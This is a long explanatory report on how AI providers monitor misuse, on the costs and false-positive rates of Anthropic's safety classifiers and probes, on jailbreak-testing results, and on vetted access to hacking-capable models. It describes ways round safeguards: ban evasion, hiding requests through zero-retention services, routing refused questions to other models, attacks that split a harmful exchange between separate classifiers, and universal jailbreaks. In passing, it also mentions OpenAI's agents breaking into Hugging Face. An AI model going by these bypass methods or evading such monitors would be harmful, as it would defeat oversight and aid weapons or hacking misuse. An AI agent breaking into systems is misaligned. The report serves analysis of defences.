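Monitoring can work alongside real-time blocking. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked someone who wanted help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Because the work was to take place at a military research institute, Anthropic investigated the blocked request further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

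Nobody knows how much abuse the investigators miss, because a provider can count the abusers it finds but not the total. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in a year for using Claude for hacking would be 83% of the total if there were 1,000 such accounts, but only about 8% if there were 10,000. For the same reason, a rise in bans can mean more abuse or better detection.

The known cases probably also overstate how well monitoring works on other kinds of misuse. GTG-1002 and the distillation campaigns needed huge numbers of requests, and that volume led to their detection. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer leaves far less evidence. Anthropic reported no malicious use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one distillation case. That is encouraging, but Mythos has few users, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it detected.

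All of this evidence comes from the providers, which choose the cases and benefit from looking vigilant. But the reports also include much that embarrasses the companies, such as Claude doing most of the work in an espionage campaign. Outsiders can sometimes confirm parts of a case. In July 2026 Microsoft independently described how the Russian espionage group that Anthropic reported had attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi. A report like this can confirm that an attack happened, but an auditor would need the provider's logs or an agreed test to determine how soon the provider noticed.

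Bans are also easy to get around. The operator of the covert biology platform returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The platform's developer had also written software that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that people may use different models at different stages of an operation.

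Anthropic answers that a worse model gives less help. It found that a researcher working on mammal-adapted bird flu had used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weaker models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical. Similarly, Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

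This reply is convincing as long as the alternatives are worse. Sharing information between companies makes it harder for a banned user to move to another hosted model, but not to an open one, so a ban hinders the user less as open models improve. Still, if the GTG-1002 hackers had run an open model on their own machines, no provider would have seen their requests or been able to warn the victims from its logs. Those warnings make monitoring worthwhile even when it prevents very little, although it has drawbacks for everyone else who uses the service.

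### The privacy cost

A provider has to keep records for weeks to find a pattern that develops over weeks. How long it keeps them depends on the product and the contract. Software scans most of the text, and people read a small part, which can include innocent users' work. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in what it called adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

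The records can also cover people who never chose the provider. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that these included working passwords for a Russian government database, an engineer's internal code from a large Chinese state company, and surveillance records that tracked one person across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The companies that passed on the requests are mainly to blame, but Anthropic's logs held enough detail for its investigators to describe the material in a public report.

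Anthropic thinks what it learns from monitoring is useful to governments, which often lack this knowledge, and hopes it will inform policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. This is reassuring when a user is designing a more dangerous virus, but a dissident or a company's lawyer might reasonably worry, because the provider decides what looks suspicious and whom to tell.

Some monitoring doesn't require reading what people write. Anthropic relied heavily on IP addresses, payment details and timing to connect the distillation accounts, and a provider could keep such data for longer than the conversations. The data would be less useful in the biology cases, where the danger was in the content of the research.

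Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after responding. These contracts suit organisations that handle confidential material. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators cannot reread the text later or piece together a task that someone has spread over many conversations.

The covert biology platform used a zero-retention service to hide its users' requests. Anthropic learned about it partly because the platform's developers had also used Claude through ordinary accounts, where they discussed their customers' annoyance at the classifiers. After the bans, the scientists kept accessing Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

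Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only if it kept some data and verified users' identities. A hospital or drug company that wants those capabilities would then have to give up some of the confidentiality of a zero-retention contract.

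## What safety classifiers cost: Anthropic's systems of 2025 and 2026

Investigators who work from logs usually find misuse after the user has the answer. When a single answer could help somebody make a chemical weapon, the provider has to stop it before the model finishes writing. Anthropic built a set of safety classifiers for this purpose in early 2025 and a successor that uses much less computing power about a year later. It published enough figures on both to estimate roughly how much computing power and people's time such a guardrail takes, and how many requests it wrongly blocks.

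### Written rules and two filters

The 2025 system began with a list of rules in plain English, which Anthropic called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the version for chemical weapons, which forbids help with acquiring, producing or spreading the most dangerous chemicals, and with getting around controls on buying them. A second list covers topics the classifiers should allow, such as common medicines, cleaning products and school chemistry. Training on examples from the second list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because it made the boundary between the two lists clearer.

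A version of Claude without trained refusals wrote most of the training examples, which were requests and answers on the topics in both lists. Other software translated and reworded them, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supplied more harmless requests. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

The team used these examples to fine-tune two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model. One became an input classifier, which reads the user's request, and the other an output classifier, which reads the answer as the main model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold. This lets users start reading at once, but some harmful text may appear before the cut-off.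 In a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, this happened about 1.2% of the time.

### What the 2025 tests showed

Anthropic published results for more than one version of the system, and the versions differed greatly in how usable they were.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype of its classifiers, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part over two months, trying to make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions for prizes of up to $15,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten questions, in more than 3,000 hours. The paper's central estimate of the time spent is 4,720 hours.

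Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. They assume that someone using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of getting each step right. With the guarded model, the same person gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one 40% of the time, and a partial answer gives a 50% chance of success. The chance of getting a step right is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. The chance of completing a ten-step process falls from 60% (0.95<sup>10</sup>) to 7% (0.77<sup>10</sup>).

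So even a guardrail that lets some harmful requests through can be useful. But the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that attackers get only one try at each, whereas a real attacker who fails at a step can ask again.

Anthropic had set the prototype to be very strict, and its main fault was that it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's public app. A company could hardly sell a service that refused requests that often, so the prototype's success against attackers is weak evidence that a usable version would stop them.

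The improved version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 computer-generated attacks. With only Claude's trained refusals in place, 86% of the attacks succeeded. Switching on the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Neither percentage estimates how often real attackers succeed. Anthropic had removed prompts that failed even against a model without refusals, which made the set unusually hard to defend against. It had also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its own collection while keeping false positives under fixed limits, so the 4.4% may be slightly too low.

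In a harder test in February 2025, a week-long public demonstration let anyone try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants had advantages that a criminal would lack, since an automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

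### What the 2025 system cost to run

To measure false positives, Anthropic ran the improved version on 5,000 conversations from its app. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The rise was not statistically significant, so the sample doesn't establish that the classifiers increased refusals.

Some users also see far more blocking than the average. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public set of chat logs. Claude itself refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in general traffic. On a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions, the false positive rate was 26%. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so a provider can reduce them by spending more on computing.

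Wider rules seem to block more harmless requests. The 0.38-point figure is for guarding against one class of weapon. When Anthropic applied its improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons, the false positive rate on its app was about 1.74%.

The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic calculated this from a sample of 1,000 exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. It multiplied the tokens each model would process by the prices it charged customers. Almost all of the extra cost came from the input classifier, which had to process everything the user sent, including long documents.

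Prices are only a rough guide to what Anthropic spends. If its profit margin was higher on the small model than on the large one, the true overhead was below 23.7%. The percentage also depends on which model the classifiers protect, because the same filter adds proportionally more to the cost of a cheaper model.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic kept testing the 2025 design and found that attackers could sometimes get a harmful exchange past both classifiers, because one saw only the request and the other only the answer. Such attacks often made the model less useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on Claude Opus 4, and its score on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They worried that attackers would find versions that reduced the model's performance less.

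Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It cut the rate of serious jailbreaks by more than half, but took 50% more compute to run than the two older classifiers combined, because it used a model the size of Haiku to read the answers. The version they compared it with used a smaller model for this.

Anthropic reduced the computing its classifiers needed by checking each exchange in two stages. A small classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check, which the user never notices.

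The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, or roughly one unit per exchange compared with three. It passes about 10% of traffic on to the large one, so 100 exchanges take 100 + 10 × 3 = 130 units with both stages, compared with 300 for the large classifier alone. Newer models and more efficient software brought further savings, and the complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

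In that arrangement, the small classifier accounted for 77% of the cost, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with something almost free. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers for each token, known as its activations or internal states. A linear probe is a short formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether an exchange is harmful:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

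Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* holds a learned weight for each number in the list, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

The probe adds very little work because it uses activations that the main model already calculates. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

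In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision on those exchanges uses both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. If the probe uses no compute and the classifier still uses three units, 100 exchanges now use 5.5 × 3 = 16.5 units. This is about an eighth of the earlier 130, which matches the saving Anthropic reported.

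A probe needs access to the model's internal states, so only someone who runs the model can use one. A company that builds an application on another firm's API would have to buy a separate classifier or rely on that firm's.

### Checking the comparisons

Anthropic compared four designs in the 2026 research. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

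| Design | Cost of the classifiers (first row = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The table gives costs relative to the older classifiers, so 3.5 means that the final system costs 3.5% as much as they did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The two figures are consistent, because if the older classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

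The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four designs. Compared with separate input and output classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold.

The improvement in refusals is much less certain. Anthropic reported an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 research to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of requests that the new system would have refused in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design for its 2026 comparison, that design refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, so Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in order to use much less compute.

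A provider also partly chooses its refusal rate when it sets the thresholds. The prototype's 44% refusal rate and the rebuilt design's 0.073% came from broadly similar technology with very different settings.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and no universal one. This is encouraging, but the counts are too small to rank the designs with much confidence. At the two-stage design's rate of serious jailbreaks, testers would have expected 1.7 in that many attempts, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. At the older design's rate, that chance would have been about 12%. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, but attackers learn as they go. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half the questions partway through the research.

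### False positives among 100 million requests

An error rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but harmful requests are so rare that most of the requests a classifier blocks can still be harmless. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, 100 of them are harmful, and its classifiers catch 95 of those:

| | 0.05% error rate | 0.38% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 |
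| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 50,000 | About 380,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1 in about 530 | 1 in about 4,000 |

Catching the remaining five harmful requests would hardly change the last row. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the error rate would have to be about one in a million, 500 times lower than 0.05%. The result also depends on how common harmful requests are, which nobody knows. With 10,000 harmful requests a day and the same catch rate, about 16% of blocked requests would be harmful at the 0.05% error rate.

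The classifier can block all of these requests by itself, but a provider that wants to ban or investigate users needs staff to review the blocked requests. If each review takes two minutes, 50,000 reviews take about 1,670 hours, or a day's work for roughly 210 people. At the higher error rate, the provider would need almost 1,600 people. Reviewers would spend about 18 hours for each harmful request they found at the lower rate, and 133 hours at the higher one.

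A provider would do better to review accounts with several blocked requests than to review every blocked request. Suppose the 100 million requests come from 5 million users who send 20 each, and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests at random. Only about 240 innocent users would have two or more blocked requests in a day, and a small team could check them all.

The 2025 tests on chemistry questions suggest that a chemist who asks about chemistry all day will be wrongly blocked much more often than a novelist. A list of accounts with repeated blocks would therefore include many legitimate scientists, and the reviewers would need enough scientific knowledge to tell them from the people they were looking for.

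### The computing bill

Suppose the same service spends $1 billion a year running its model, or about 2.7 cents per request. Classifiers with a 23.7% overhead would add $237 million a year, while a 1% overhead would add $10 million. If Anthropic had stopped at the exchange classifier, which cost 50% more than the classifiers with the 23.7% overhead, it would have added about $356 million.

At the lower overhead, staff could cost more than computing. If reviewers are paid $25 an hour, checking 50,000 blocked requests a day would cost about $15 million a year, 50% more than running the classifiers. Reducing false positives would then save more money than making the classifiers cheaper. A provider that reviewed only a small sample of blocked requests would spend far less, but it would learn less about who was trying to misuse the model.

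OpenAI has given a much higher figure for its own safety work. When it released its gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025, it said that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. Anthropic's percentages are instead additions to the computing power used by the model itself. Measured that way, OpenAI's 16% would be about 19%.

OpenAI's figure is a maximum, and it probably covers more kinds of harm than Anthropic's weapons classifiers do, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's method is wasteful. OpenAI has also used a two-stage system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast filter checks whether a conversation touches on a dangerous subject, and a classifier that needs more compute reads only the conversations that do.

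### Testers, labellers and delay

Bounties cost much less than these sums. Anthropic paid $95,000 for the attacks on its 2025 prototype, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and $55,000 after the public demonstration, or about $15 an hour. Most of the money went to people whose attacks at least partly worked, so many participants probably earned nothing. In the 2026 tests, the largest prize rose to $35,000. The totals exclude the cost of the staff who ran the programmes, checked the reports and built the classifiers, which Anthropic has not published.

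The tests also found faults outside the classifiers. One report on the 2025 prototype looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered a software error that let the system show up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. A provider therefore has to retest the complete service even when it changes only the software around a classifier.

Classifiers also need labelled examples, and people used to do much of the labelling. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a tool to detect such material. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and some described lasting distress from what they had read.

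Synthetic data removes much of the need for this, because a model writes the harmful examples and the rules determine their labels. But Anthropic still paid contractors for harmless requests, and somebody has to read at least some of what the classifiers block. Weapons chemistry is probably less upsetting to read than descriptions of child abuse, so a provider that filters for abuse has to take more care of its reviewers.

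Safety classifiers can delay both individual answers and product releases. The output classifier and the probe work while the model is writing, which avoids a long wait before each answer. Product delays are harder to avoid. The 2025 prototype was still too strict to use after two months of attacks. Delaying sales of a leading model by a few weeks could easily cost more than running the classifiers for a year at a 1% overhead.

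### How long a bypass takes

Researchers can measure a guardrail's strength by how long an expert needs to defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. On the first, the institute's testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. On the second, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

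The institute had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding of none in 1,736 hours, because the institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, before Anthropic's trial of the final system. The testers also differ. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's two-stage design either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Hours of testing are therefore hard to compare unless the testers have similar skills and equipment.

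Protection is also much weaker outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, said that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours on one model, while other harmful categories on the same model took about ten minutes. The institute attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. More capable models were barely more resistant to attack than less capable ones.

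Developers could add classifiers for other subjects, and using probes would require little extra computing, but the false positives would add up. Ten classifiers that each wrongly blocked a different 0.05% of traffic would together block 0.5%, or 500,000 requests a day in the example above. Hacking would be especially difficult because the same request can come from a criminal or from somebody repairing their own system.

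By 2026 some developers had strengthened their defences in that field as well. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, says the institute needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The report also gives an idea of what independent testing costs. The institute has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, though it does much more than attack guardrails. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year.

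In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models by running 1,500 attacks on each, all built from publicly documented methods. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for those above $14,200. Someone who invents a new method might still succeed against either of them, and an attacker who only needs a capable model can choose Grok or Gemini instead.

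A government or a well-funded criminal group can easily spare seven hours of expert time, or even $14,200. Either is a bigger obstacle for a lone amateur, but only until an expert publishes a working method. The protection therefore depends partly on how quickly the provider learns of a new jailbreak and updates its classifiers. Bounties help because they give whoever finds a jailbreak a reason to report it.

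## Access for vetted users only: Project Glasswing and OpenAI Daybreak

Criminals and defenders can send a model the same requests about hacking, so a provider may offer a model with fewer guardrails only to people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has confirmed. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026 with models that were unusually good at hacking. Anthropic began by choosing the users itself, while OpenAI let people apply and prove who they were.

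### Anthropic's invitation list

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks and that the skill came from its training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

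Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to gain time. It expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, and worried that some would release them without safeguards. In June it estimated that other developers would need 6 to 12 months. Project Glasswing, the programme Anthropic set up around the model, would let the people who maintain the most widely used software find and repair flaws before then.

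The announcement names 12 launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access.

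On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose these organisations because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got access.

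This rule makes sense for a short list, because one repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But a hospital or a town council mostly runs software made by others, so it has to wait for them to release an update, and it gets no help with the systems it has built itself.

Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a scan that read 20 million tokens of code and wrote 2 million tokens of notes and test programs would cost $750, so the credits would cover about 133,000 such scans. By November, a successor, Mythos 5.2, cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same scan would then cost $240, so for most companies approval was a bigger obstacle than price.

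Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. Each dollar of cash may have done more good than a dollar of credits, because cash can pay people to repair flaws, which soon proved harder than finding them.

### Ten thousand flaws and 75 patches

Anthropic reported on 22 May, in a second post titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were that serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

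Mozilla's result is better evidence of the model's value than the total, because Mozilla searched similar code with two models. However, it may have searched harder the second time. Outsiders could not check the 10,000 figure because partners keep most flaws secret until users have installed the fixes.

More detail is available on open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, and six independent security firms assessed most of the findings that people have checked:

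| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include 175 that Anthropic reported without a full check because maintainers had asked to see them directly. If the unchecked findings are as reliable as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. Maintainers had patched 14% of the flaws they knew about.

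The share is low partly because many reports were recent and maintainers sometimes publish a repair without announcing it. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked it to slow down.

Companies repair their own code faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning tool, Claude Security, customers used it with the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Much of this work therefore did not require Mythos, which defenders needed for the flaws that ordinary models miss. Attackers with ordinary models are also less likely to find those flaws.

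Finding flaws early does little for defenders if they haven't fixed them by the time the next model arrives. On 22 June, only 11 weeks after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI released the full version of its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws, it scored 85.6%, while Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI also vetted its users, so the ability did not reach everyone that day, but Anthropic could no longer decide alone how long defenders would have to fix flaws.

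### Outsiders on the first day

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where they collected information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's past naming habits, which it knew from an earlier leak at Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

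If Bloomberg's account is right, the group still had access two weeks after launch, so monitoring had not led Anthropic to cut it off, perhaps because the group's requests looked harmless. Anthropic had checked the organisations on its list, but people at its contractors could also reach the model, and an address that outsiders can guess is a weak barrier. Tech Brew (2026) noted in its headline that the group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

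The damage was still more limited than when Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. The group could send requests to Mythos Preview but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could end the access once it found out.

### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Much as Anthropic did two months later, it reasoned that many developers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, and it wanted defenders to have such models early. It differed from Anthropic over how many defenders to let in. Individuals could pass an automated identity check, and organisations could apply for a limited partnership, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

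A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused requests from vetted users less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Glasswing had about 50 participants at the time.

In August OpenAI divided its vetted users into two tiers under the name Daybreak, which it described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, who review code, analyse malware, respond to break-ins and check repairs. They get OpenAI's general models without the outer filters that screen the public's requests about hacking. Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes attack, such as penetration testers, who break into a client's systems to find weak points.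 They also get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained for this work.

Blue met a need, as many defenders were running into high refusal rates on leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while dealing with the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. A victim has no time to apply for access during an attack, so a programme like this helps only those who joined beforehand.

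OpenAI uses several checks, and each deals with a different problem:

- **Identity verification** links an account to a real person or organisation. This makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban.
- **Legal attestation** is a signed promise to work only on systems the user owns or has permission to test. It won't stop a criminal, but it gives OpenAI grounds to act against a customer who breaks it.
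- **Monitoring** looks for misuse after approval, because a genuine security consultant can also be dishonest.
- **Hardware security keys**, which OpenAI has required on individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September, are small devices that the user needs in order to sign in. A key works only with the genuine website, so a thief who tricks someone into typing a password on a fake page still can't get in.

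OpenAI also prohibits approved users from reselling access or passing it on to their own customers without a separate agreement. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval.

### Two layers of refusal

OpenAI tested how often each version of its model complied with requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. The results show that the guardrails have two layers. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of the requests. The same model answered 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%.

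So if a user sent 1,000 of these requests, removing the filters would produce only five more answers. The other refusals come from the model's training, and OpenAI had to train a different model to get rid of them. One request was for a tool to get past a Mac's password prompts and read Chrome's stored cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without its filters, as did the previous special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which answered 57.3% of requests overall.

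The outer filters may do more than they appear to, because they may block the same requests that the model refuses. When the model refuses anyway, nobody can see what the filters would have stopped. To find out, OpenAI would have to run them around a model that complies. The filters matter most when a jailbreak defeats the model's trained refusals, because they are then the only layer left.

The figures don't make Blue useless, because OpenAI chose requests riskier than the code review and malware analysis Blue is meant for. The 2.0% does show that Blue is of little use to a penetration tester, who needs Red.

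The test is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't tell how representative its requests are. It also measures willingness rather than skill. On OpenAI's skill tests, the special model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. It did worse on a test that also gave credit for a good written report, probably because its reports were shorter. On the hardest test of building an exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 steps, and the gap narrowed at 600. Contrary to OpenAI's published results, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the special model had won every test.

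These results suggest that vetting matters less than it would if GPT-5.6-Cyber were far more skilled than the public model. Much of what a criminal would gain by getting into Daybreak Red is a model of similar skill that rarely refuses, and a successful jailbreak of the public model would also provide that.

Anthropic instead uses the same underlying model for Mythos 5.2 and the one it sells to the public, but with different safeguards. It therefore doesn't have to train a special version for approved users, and they get new capabilities as soon as everyone else does.

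### The limits on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

Daybreak became stricter as OpenAI's models improved. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber and rated it Critical for hacking, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

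OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers, and said it would extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks. At the end of November, an organisation still needed separate approval. It also had to send its requests from approved network addresses, so that a stolen password alone would not give access from elsewhere.

OpenAI tightened access to its general models too. By then OpenAI listed these rules:

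| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Same safeguards as the public, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Same safeguards as the public | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

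A freelance researcher with Blue access could use GPT-6 Sol for security work with fewer refusals, but got the same refusals as everyone else on GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI had described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals. By the end of November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although OpenAI had made some exceptions, so the freelancer had no ordinary way to get access to Astra's full hacking capabilities.

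### Who should choose the defenders

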